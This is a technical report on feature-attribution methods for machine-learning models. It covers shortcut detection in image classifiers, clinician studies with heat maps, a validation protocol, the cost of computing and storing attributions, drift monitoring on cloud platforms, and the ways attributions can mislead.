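Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the tag. By contrast, the blurred background was hard to see in the maps even when the researchers knew it was there.

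To simulate an unsuspected shortcut, the researchers compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity between their heat maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which counts as weak, and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The maps therefore often differed, but a tester normally has only one of the two networks and nothing to compare it with. A heat map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

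*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Both positions could be right if attributions contain traces of the shortcut that software can measure but a person wouldn't recognise. That would be a reason to compare many attributions automatically, as SpRAy does, rather than look at them one by one.

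In the second part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. These were the median ratings:

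| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. Heat maps, at least, seem more useful than the paper's conclusion that none of the methods was effective would suggest, because they left the sound model's rating at 4. However, a 3 is only a neutral rating. It would help if the validation procedure treats doubt as a reason to run another test, but otherwise the model would probably go into use.

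*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that evaluations with planted shortcuts might not transfer to real situations. A planted tag can match its class perfectly and always look the same, whereas a natural shortcut may match its class only partly, vary in appearance and be mixed with useful information, which could make it harder to see. On the other hand, a hospital's validation team may know more about its scanners and patients than the participants knew about these models.

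### Heat maps beside a diagnosis

If testers miss a fault, the doctor who uses the model might still notice it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

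Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three it came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians received heat maps with the advice, and the other 231 received the advice alone. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how this changed with AI advice, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

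| AI advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have slightly increased the harm, made no difference or given useful but incomplete protection. Even a 7.2-point reduction would have left clinicians less accurate than without AI.

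In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps showed evidence of the fault by highlighting areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. But to recognise the fault, a clinician had to notice the bones, connect their density with age and realise that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of disease. Jabbour says that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

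The experiment is poor evidence about formal validation, because each clinician saw only a few biased cases and was trying to diagnose a patient, not to test a model. A validator can compare hundreds of heat maps and notice that they keep highlighting the bones. But the experiment is strong evidence against skipping this work and relying on a hospital's doctors to catch the faults.

### Features with names

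All these experiments used images, where the reviewer has to work out what a highlighted area represents. In a table, even an unsuspected shortcut may be easy to recognise because each column has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables in hospital records, which nobody had selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visit is informative because staff tend to call a priest when they expect a patient to die. But if visiting habits changed, the model could misjudge patients whose medical condition was the same.

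People can miss a model's faults even when its features have readable names. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants could see the exact coefficients of linear models that predicted house prices, yet found it hard to identify the models' mistakes. Better attribution methods alone would not have helped, because a linear model's coefficients already describe it completely.

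### A test protocol

The experiments suggest that reviewers should use attributions to form suspicions and then test those suspicions by changing the input. A validation team could do this in five steps:

1. Before computing any attributions, list the features that the model may use, those it may not and those that need discussion. For a chest X-ray, the lungs would be acceptable, side markers unacceptable and pacemaker wires a matter for a doctor to decide. Agreeing on the list first makes it harder to invent a justification for whatever the heat map shows.
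2. Draw random samples of both correct and wrong predictions from every class and every known source of data. The correct ones matter because a shortcut may have produced them, as the copyright tag did for horses.
3. Compute the attributions and have an expert in the subject compare them with the list, preferably without knowing which predictions were wrong.
4. Turn each suspicion into a change to the input, with a control and a threshold chosen in advance.
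5. Record every suspicion, the test and its result, including suspicions that turned out to be unfounded.

In *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022) argue that a bank should base its tests on the problem and on how it will use the results, not on the type of model. For models that support critical decisions, they recommend identifying the main drivers of the results and checking that these are plausible, whether the model is a transparent scorecard or a neural network. This is easier with a scorecard, but a scorecard can still contain an unacceptable feature.

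In the second step, the sample size determines which patterns the reviewers are likely to see. Janizek, who worked with DeGrave, warned in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems only become clear over many. If a shortcut affects a share q of predictions, a random sample of n includes at least one of them with probability

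1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a shortcut affects 2% of predictions, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected prediction, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. If the reviewer recognises the shortcut only half the time, the effective share falls to 1%, and a 95% chance of recognising it at least once requires a sample of 299. These sample sizes are minimums, because one suspicious heat map may not be enough to reveal a pattern.

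The clinical checklist *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In each group, the team counts how often each feature is among the main contributors and calculates the mean and standard deviation. A feature that dominates the false positives but rarely appears elsewhere may explain the false alarms. If the same features dominate both correct and incorrect predictions, the comparison won't separate them. For images, Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and computing attributions for the class that the shortcut would favour. A heat map for another class may not show the shortcut.

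The fourth step can use the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to establish that their networks were faulty. Suppose a team suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag, and has 200 untagged X-rays that the model classifies as healthy. The team pastes the tag onto all of them, and 90 change to "diseased". If pasting a random patch of the same size changes only 6, the tag affects the predictions. If the patch changes 85, the model is probably reacting to the edit itself.

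Even without a specific suspicion, the team can cover everything on the acceptable list, such as the lungs, and test the model on what remains. If it still diagnoses patients much better than chance, it must be getting information from somewhere else. This test is useful because, as *Mask of Truth* points out, methods for detecting bias often target a single type and depend on prior knowledge of it. The cover needs a standard shape, though, because one that follows the outline of the lungs would still reveal their size.

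The record should include the model version, the attribution method and baseline, the sample, the change to the input, the control, the result and the decision, so that someone else can repeat the test. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues similarly want the history of data and parameters archived for models that keep learning, so that a bank can reproduce earlier results after the model has changed.

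### If the attributions look clean

If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen heat maps and find nothing wrong, they have learned that, according to this method and baseline, the model rarely relies visibly on features they would recognise as unacceptable. The model could still have several kinds of fault.

A heat map can miss a shortcut that has no specific location in the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for COVID-19. These affect the whole image, so a heat map centred on the lungs would look reassuring even if the model were using them. A model may also rely on the right region but the wrong information in it, such as signs of the patient's age in the lungs. A test sample from one hospital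 also can't show how the model responds to markings that only other hospitals use.

The attribution method may also be at fault. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced much the same heat maps regardless of the weights in the network's higher layers. Clean maps from such a method are weak evidence about what the network has learned.

A visual review may establish little about whether a model is faulty. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of all candidate models contain a serious shortcut, and that reviewers raise concerns about 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. Of 100 models, 20 faulty and 35 sound ones would pass, so a clean review lowers the probability that a model is faulty from 50% to 36% (20 out of 55). If the reviewers do raise concerns, the probability rises to 67%, which is a good reason to test the model further but not enough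 to reject it. A validation team would have to measure its own rates, for instance by secretly including models with planted faults among those it reviews.

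## How can attributions be kept available in live operation?

A model in live use may make thousands of predictions a day, and a customer, auditor or engineer may ask about any of them months later. The organisation running the model has to decide when to compute attributions and what to store so that a later calculation gives the same numbers. It can also track attributions over time to detect changes in the data.

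### The cost of one attribution

Suppose a model has 20 features and takes 5 milliseconds to return an output. An exact Shapley calculation needs about a million outputs, so one attribution would take about 87 minutes. A 21st feature would double that. The practical methods need far less work:

| Method | Work for one attribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, d features | 2ᵈ outputs | 1,048,576 outputs for 20 features |
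| Sampled Shapley values, m random orders | m(d − 1) + 2 outputs | 192 outputs for 10 orders |
| TreeSHAP | Roughly T × L × D² simple steps | 400,000 steps for 500 trees |
| Gradient × input | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
| Integrated Gradients, k steps | k gradients | 50 gradients for 50 steps |
| Learned explainer | 1 run of a second network | 1 run, after training |

With a single baseline, the 192 model outputs for sampled Shapley values take about a second at 5 milliseconds each. If the software instead fills in absent features from 100 background records, it runs the model 100 times for each set of features, and the same attribution takes about 96 seconds. Halving the sampling error requires sampling four times as many feature orders.

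TreeSHAP needs no sampling because it tracks all the feature sets together as it moves down each tree. The number of steps grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. With 32 leaves and a depth of 5, 500 trees need 500 × 32 × 25 = 400,000 steps, which an ordinary processor can complete in milliseconds. This figure applies to the version that uses the record counts stored in the trees to represent absent features. The version that uses background data takes longer as those data grow.

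Computing a neural network's gradient for all features together takes only a few times as much computation as producing one output, whether there are 20 features or 20,000. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* therefore recommends Integrated Gradients for differentiable models, especially those with many features, and describes sampled Shapley values as requiring more computation than necessary for these models.

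A learned explainer moves most of the computation to a training phase. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second network to predict Shapley values. During training, FastSHAP draws random inputs and random sets of features, and compares the model's output for each set with the output implied by the predicted attributions. This is the same regression as in Kernel SHAP, but a single network learns to solve it for all inputs. If training takes 20 million model outputs, it uses as much computation as about 104,000 sampled attributions. An operator that needs 10,000 attributions a day would make up for the training computation in less than two weeks, but not if it replaced the model every week, because each new model needs a new explainer.

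Rerunning a sampled calculation gives slightly different numbers each time, and their spread shows how large the sampling error is. A learned explainer returns the same numbers every time, even if they are wrong, so the operator should check some of them against a long sampled calculation.

### Every prediction, on request or in batches

An operator can compute attributions with every prediction, on request, or in scheduled batches. Google Cloud's service, for example, offers online explanations, which are returned with the prediction, and batch explanations.

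Computing the attribution with every prediction is the safest way to keep a correct record, because the right model, input and baseline are all in use then. At 10,000 predictions a day and one second per attribution, this takes about 2 hours 47 minutes of computing time a day. The software can return the prediction first and compute the attribution afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to wait the extra second. With TreeSHAP, there is usually little reason not to do this.

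If only 2% of cases lead to a question, computing attributions on request reduces the daily computing time to about three minutes. But the operator then has to keep every old model working for as long as someone may ask about its predictions. Batches suit monitoring and global rankings, which need only a random sample of cases. An overnight batch can also produce individual attributions if it uses the model version that made the predictions, even when a newer version has since replaced it.

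Attributions for tabular data take little storage space. Storing 20 four-byte numbers for each of 10,000 daily predictions takes about 290 megabytes a year. Heat maps are much larger. At the same volume, storing one number for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take about 730 gigabytes a year before compression, so an operator might store only the image and recompute its heat map when needed.

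### What to store

To reproduce an attribution, an operator needs:

- the input, both as it arrived and as the model received it after preprocessing
- the versions of the model, the preprocessing code and the attribution software
- the method and its settings, including the number of orders or steps, and which output it explains (for example, a probability or a raw score)
- the baseline or background data
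- the random seed, if the method uses sampling
- the model's output for the input and for the baseline.

The attribution itself is also worth storing, in case the software stops working. The recorded settings need to be the ones used in the calculation, because the model's saved configuration may differ. Google Cloud, for example, lets a user override the baseline and most other settings in a single request for an explanation.

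The seed matters most when the software draws few orders. In the credit score example with two features, income contributed 4 points in one order and 10 in the other, so its Shapley value is 7. If the software draws two orders at random, it returns 7 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* uses two orders. That may be enough to monitor an average over many predictions, but not to explain one customer's score.

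Monitoring logs may not be complete enough to serve as this record. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a sampling rate that sets the share of prediction requests to log. At a rate of 0.5, the log omits half the requests, so the operator can't use it to explain those predictions later.

### When the model, the preprocessing or the baseline changes

An attribution for a past decision has to come from the model that made the decision. A retrained model may give the same applicant the same score but use the features differently, so its attributions don't explain the earlier decision. An explainer trained on the old model is a particular risk because it will keep returning plausible numbers after the update, with no error message.

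A change in preprocessing can alter an attribution even if the model file stays the same. In the first example, the lender's score is 200 + 4 × income − 30 × missed payments, and the baseline is the average applicant. If an applicant leaves income blank and the software fills in the average of 40, income contributes 0. If a later version fills in 35 for the same form, income contributes −20 and the score is 20 points lower. An operator that stored the original score would notice the difference when rerunning the case.

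This check doesn't detect a change of baseline. The applicant who earned 30 and had missed three payments scored 230 whatever the baseline, but the attribution depends on it:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, 1 missed payment | 330 | −40 | −60 |
| Income 42, 1.2 missed payments | 332 | −48 | −54 |
| Income 47.5, 2 missed payments | 330 | −70 | −30 |

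Storing only the baseline score would reveal the change in the second row but not in the third, where the score is again 330. The operator therefore has to keep the baseline data itself. If that data consists of real customer records, deleting one changes the baseline slightly, which is a practical reason to use a fixed average or synthetic records instead.

### When a vendor returns only outputs

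An operator that rents a model through an online interface may have to pay for every altered copy of an input it submits. At a tenth of a cent per request, 10,000 predictions a day cost €10. Explaining each of them with ten sampled feature orders would cost another €1,910 a day.

The operator also can't rerun a version that the vendor has withdrawn, so it's safer to compute and store attributions for important decisions while the version is still available than to wait for requests. A vendor could also return attributions with its outputs, if it states the method and the baseline. Alternatively, the operator could train a tree model to imitate the vendor's outputs and explain that model with TreeSHAP. This takes little compute, but the attributions describe the imitation and can be wrong wherever it differs from the vendor's model.

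### Watching for attribution drift

Operators often can't measure a live model's accuracy until long after it makes its predictions. Google Cloud gives fraud detection, lending and online advertising as tasks where the true outcome may arrive days, weeks or months later. In the meantime, its engineers monitor the input distribution and the attributions instead. Attribution drift occurs when different features come to drive the model's outputs over time.

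Amazon Web Services (AWS) reduces this change to a single number in SageMaker Clarify, its tool for explaining models and checking them for bias. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a comparison between the global ranking of features in the training data and the ranking in live data. The measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

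iDCG = Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a is always the feature's attribution in the training data. Dividing by the logarithm gives later positions less weight. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.631 and the third 0.5. If the ranking hasn't changed, NDCG is 1.

Suppose features A, B and C have training scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A and B swap places in the live data. Then

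DCG = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.631 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.729

iDCG = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.631 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.839

and NDCG is 0.729 / 0.839 = 0.87. SageMaker Clarify raises an alert below 0.90, so this swap would trigger one. Other changes to the same model give different results:

| Live scores of A, B and C | Live ranking | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | B, A, C | 0.87 | Yes |
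| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | A, C, B | 0.97 | No |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | C, B, A | 0.70 | Yes |

In the first row, A has lost almost half its attribution and C's has more than tripled, but NDCG stays at 1 because the order is the same. In the second row, A and B are nearly tied, so a small random change could switch the alert on or off. The formula uses the live scores only to sort the features, so a narrow lead has the same effect as a large one.

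The measure works worst when features have similar scores in training. If A, B and C start at 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, even a complete reversal of the ranking gives 0.97. The measure would not trigger an alert if C rose to 0.80 and A fell to 0.05. An operator should therefore also track the size of each feature's attribution.

An alert from SageMaker doesn't identify the feature responsible. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log entry contains only the overall score, because the check evaluates all the global SHAP values together. The sample entry is also confusing because it describes a score of 0.76 as exceeding the threshold of 0.9, when the problem is that the score is below the threshold.

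Google's monitoring instead has a threshold for each feature. It compares live attributions either with those in the training data, to detect what Google calls skew, or with earlier live attributions, to detect what it calls drift. It sends an alert when the statistical distance between the two distributions exceeds the threshold, which is 0.3 by default. The check runs every 24 hours by default and can run as often as once an hour. A newer version uses the SHAP value as its metric, and the sample code sets a threshold of 0.0003. The operator can't simply copy that number, because a suitable threshold depends on the scale of the model's output. One way to choose a threshold is to run the check on past months without known problems and count the alerts.

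Google's documentation also suggests adding up the attributions of related columns, such as a loan's grade, subgrade and purpose, and monitoring the total. This avoids alerts when attribution only moves from one related column to another.

### What the providers still offer in 2026

Both companies are withdrawing from parts of this business. AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor, the service that runs the drift checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source tools and lists attribution drift among the functions they support. However, its instructions cover data quality, model quality and bias, but not attribution drift.

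Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, which computes the attributions, on 16 March 2026 and will shut down its interfaces on 16 March 2027. It refers users to the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* still says that the newer version of its monitoring service can check attributions, but that version is a preview and its attribution check appears to depend on the explanation service. An operator starting now would do better to run an open-source library itself. An existing customer that relies on Google to compute old attributions on request needs to export the data required to compute them, or the attributions themselves, before the shutdown.

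### Does attribution shift detect trouble earlier?

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a more sensitive test than comparing rankings:

1. Compute attributions for validation data that resemble the training data, and for the new data.
2. Label each attribution "old" or "new".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the attributions alone.
4. Measure its AUC on attributions held out from that training. A value near 0.5 means that it can't distinguish them, and a higher value means that the model is using its features differently.
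5. Look at the classifier's coefficients to see which features changed.

The researchers compared attributions with inputs and predictions in constructed examples. The table shows which kind of monitoring detects each change and how the change affects accuracy if the model has learned the original relationship exactly.

| What changes | Each input separately | Predictions | Attributions | Accuracy |
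|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of a column the model ignores | Detected | Not detected | Not detected | Unchanged |
| Two features exchange ranges in a model that adds them | Detected | Not detected | Detected | Unchanged |
| Correlation between two features that the model multiplies | Not detected | Detected | Detected | Unchanged |
| Relationship between the inputs and the outcome | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Falls |

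The first row shows the advantage over input monitoring. A column that the model ignores can change completely without affecting any attribution, so it causes no false alarm. In the second row, one feature's range moves from 0–1 to 1–2, and the other's does the opposite. Their sum has the same distribution as before, so only the inputs and the attributions show the change. According to Google's documentation, large attribution drift in the most important features usually means large drift in the predictions, but the changes can cancel out, as they do here.

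For the third row, the researchers raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 and drew 50,000 records before and after. Separate tests on each feature found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The SHAP values shifted because each feature is attributed half of the product of the two features, and the average product rose from 0 to 0.2. A joint test of both features would also have detected the change, and monitoring the predictions did detect it.

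The case in the fourth row is the most serious for an operator. Suppose interest rates rise and borrowers with the same incomes and payment records begin to default twice as often. The lender's model still receives the same inputs and returns the same scores, so its attributions can't change either. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a shift or predict a loss of accuracy. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), extends the work and reaches the same conclusion.

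In these examples, attribution monitoring raises an alarm twice when accuracy is unchanged and raises none when accuracy falls. An alarm is still a good reason to investigate, because real models are less exact than these and often do become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The examples support the claim that attributions show whether a data change affects how the model reaches its outputs, and which features are involved, but not the broader claim that monitoring them detects trouble earlier.

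The experiment on real data has the same limit. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from across the United States. Their detector found the smallest shift in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This ordering is plausible but doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost in either place.

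Checking each feature's attributions separately can also miss a change in the predictions. Mougan Navarro shows this by comparing two groups of people, and the same example works for two periods. Suppose a model subtracts one yes-or-no feature from another, and each is 1 half the time. In training the two are independent, so the output can be −1, 0 or 1. In live use they always match, so the output is always 0. Each feature's attributions have the same distribution as before, so separate thresholds would raise no alarm. Even a linear classifier given both attributions, the kind Mougan and colleagues used in 2023, would miss the change. A tree-based classifier or a simple check on the predictions could detect it.

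### Responding to an alarm

Monitoring can raise alarms when nothing important has changed. An operator that tests 20 features every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, can expect 73 false alarms a year. With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the alarm threshold should depend on the size of the change as well as its p-value.

The settings must also match. Suppose a feature adds 3 points in half of the orders and subtracts 3 in the other half, so its true attribution is 0. With two sampled orders, its average absolute attribution is 1.5 points, but with thousands of orders it is close to 0. Increasing the number of orders would make the feature appear to lose importance even though the model and the data had not changed.

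Refreshing the baseline can also hide a real change. If the average income of the lender's applicants falls from 40 to 30, the average contribution of income falls from 0 to −40 points against the old baseline. If the monitoring software recalculates the baseline from the new applicants, the average contribution returns to 0. For monitoring, the baseline should therefore stay fixed until the operator deliberately replaces it, and the operator should then run the old and new baselines in parallel for a while to compare their results.

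Once the operator has ruled out these causes, they can check the data pipeline next. Google's list of common causes includes changes to data sources and logging, seasonal changes in user behaviour, and updates to another model that supplies one of the features. The attributions can narrow the search by showing which feature changed. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the operator needs true outcomes for at least some recent predictions. If accuracy is around 90%, a random sample of 400 predictions is enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points.

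## Why can attributions mislead?

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead. Its value depends on choices that a chart rarely shows, such as the baseline and the treatment of correlated features. It also depends on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to train. Even if the value is exact and every choice is stated, the reader can't infer from it what would happen if a feature changed.

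### The choice of baseline

Under the credit score f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, an applicant with a steady income (a = 1) and a clean repayment record (b = 1) scores 22. The Shapley values were 7 and 5 against a baseline with neither. Other baselines are just as easy to defend, and they give different values:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0, 0) | 10 | 7 | 5 |
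| Clean record only (0, 1) | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Steady income only (1, 0) | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| All four kinds of applicant, equally common | 14.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The second row breaks down the 10-point difference between this applicant and someone with a clean record but no steady income. Both people have a clean record, so it accounts for none of the difference and its attribution is 0. The applicant would still lose 8 points without the clean record, so the 0 doesn't mean that the record has no effect on the score.

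Attribution methods that compare an input with a baseline give zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. With Integrated Gradients, for example, a black pixel gets zero against a black baseline, so if a network recognises an animal by its black markings, the heat map leaves those markings blank.

The reader's question should determine the baseline. If a refused applicant wants to know how she differs from people who got the loan, the baseline should come from approved applicants. An engineer looking for unusual inputs would do better with the average of the training data. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value on risk models, an all-zero baseline gave attributions inconsistent with those from versions that fill in absent features with values from real data.

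### Features that move together

Suppose the lender switches to g = 10 + 12a, which does not use the repayment record, b. Half of its customers have a = b = 1 and the other half have a = b = 0. A customer at (1, 1) scores 22 and the average score is 16, so there are 6 points to attribute.

The result depends on how the method calculates the expected score when only b = 1 is given. If it ignores the correlation, it draws a from all customers. The expected score stays at 16, so income gets 6 points and the record gets 0. If it takes the correlation into account, b = 1 implies a = 1 and the expected score is 22. Whichever feature comes first then adds all 6 points. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 3, so the record receives credit although the formula never uses it.

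Breaking the correlation shows which inputs the formula uses, while respecting it shows how much each value would tell someone about the score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". An auditor who asks whether the lender's formula contains the repayment record needs the attributions of 6 and 0. If b were a protected characteristic that the lender had left out of the formula, the 3 points attributed to it would show that scores still vary with it.

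*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, mentions the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender wasn't an input. An attribution over the model's actual inputs has no entry for gender. An analyst could add gender as a column that the model ignores and use a method that accounts for correlations between features, but a non-zero value for gender would show only an association, not its cause.

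Breaking the correlation has its own weakness, because it runs the model on customers who don't exist, such as (1, 0). The data place no limits on what a model does there. The three formulas below give identical scores to every real customer:

| Formula | Correlation broken (a, b) | Correlation respected (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 12a | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |
| 10 + 12b | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |
| 10 − 8a + 20b | −4, 10 | 3, 3 |

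The attributions in the middle column correctly describe three different formulas. But no test on the lender's customers could show which formula is better, so chance may decide which one the training produces. From the last row, someone might conclude that the lender penalises a steady income, although no real customer loses points for having one.

Accounting for correlations between features is also difficult in practice. Cickovic and Serafino point out that it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of computation and is unreliable when there are many features. Methods that use causal knowledge need a causal diagram, which most projects don't have.

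### An experiment with known coefficients

Cickovic and Serafino used two synthetic datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, to test how much correlation between features matters. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few much stronger correlations. They consider this pattern typical of credit and economic data.

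They trained four kinds of model (linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence varies one feature and records the model's average prediction. Permutation importance shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy. They repeated the procedure 500 times and compared each ranking with the order of the true weights, using Spearman's rank correlation for the top ten features.

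This measure is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. In a list of ten, swapping the first and fifth features lowers it to 0.81, and swapping the first and eighth lowers it to 0.41.

With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight entered it.

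These results are strong evidence against reading a ranking as a list of what drives the outcome. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because the experiment compares attributions with the process that generated the data rather than with the models. Suppose the true process uses only column a, but a model trained on a and a nearly identical column b learns 10 + 12b. An attribution that gives all the credit to b is faithful to the model, yet it would count as an error in this experiment. Comparing the linear regression's attributions with its fitted coefficients would show whether the errors come from the attribution method or from the model.

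The experiment also can't show that an average correlation of 0.20 is enough to cause the damage, because the few strongly correlated features may account for much of it.

### Different methods on the same model

Methods can also disagree about a single fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, cite 2022 work by Krishna and others that documented this "disagreement problem". A small example shows how it arises. A lender gives 10 points to anyone who has a guarantor or collateral, with no extra points for having both, and 4 points for a clean record. For an applicant who has all three, against a baseline with none, three simple methods give:

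| Method | Guarantor | Collateral | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature (occlusion) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Occlusion gives the guarantor and the collateral 0 each, because the applicant could lose either one without losing a point, so it ranks the clean record first. The other two methods rank the clean record last. All three calculations are correct. Occlusion's result is useful if the applicant wants to know whether she can release her guarantor, but the two zeros are badly misleading if she wants to know what earned her the points.

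An analyst who runs several methods and reports only the most convenient ranking could therefore justify almost any explanation of such a model. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the attributions are correct, because the methods may share an assumption. For the original credit score, occlusion and gradient × input agreed only because both counted the interaction twice.

### Retraining the same model

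Retraining a model can change its attributions even if the method, baseline and data stay the same. Training usually involves randomness, for example in a network's starting weights or in the rows used to train each decision tree. When two features, a and b, carry nearly the same information, this randomness can determine which one the model relies on, so training could produce either 10 + 12a or 10 + 12b.

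In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree uses income, it removes much of the error that a closely related feature, such as the debt-to-income ratio, could also have explained, so later trees have less use for that feature. Caraker and colleagues calculate that boosting should use the feature chosen first 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. For a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times. In their simulations the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the imbalance. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance tends to average out.

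Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, turn this problem into an impossibility theorem. They consider three requirements for a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is a different sense of completeness from the one used so far.)

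The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

The proof is short. Suppose that a complete ranking places income above the debt ratio. Some retrained model relies more on the debt ratio than on income, so a faithful ranking of that model must reverse the order. But a stable ranking must keep the order the same, which is a contradiction. Any ranking must therefore change with the model, misdescribe some models or allow ties.

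Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so there is little reason to doubt the logic. But the conclusion is less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests. If two models rely on different features, accurate descriptions of them must differ. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the values for each model.

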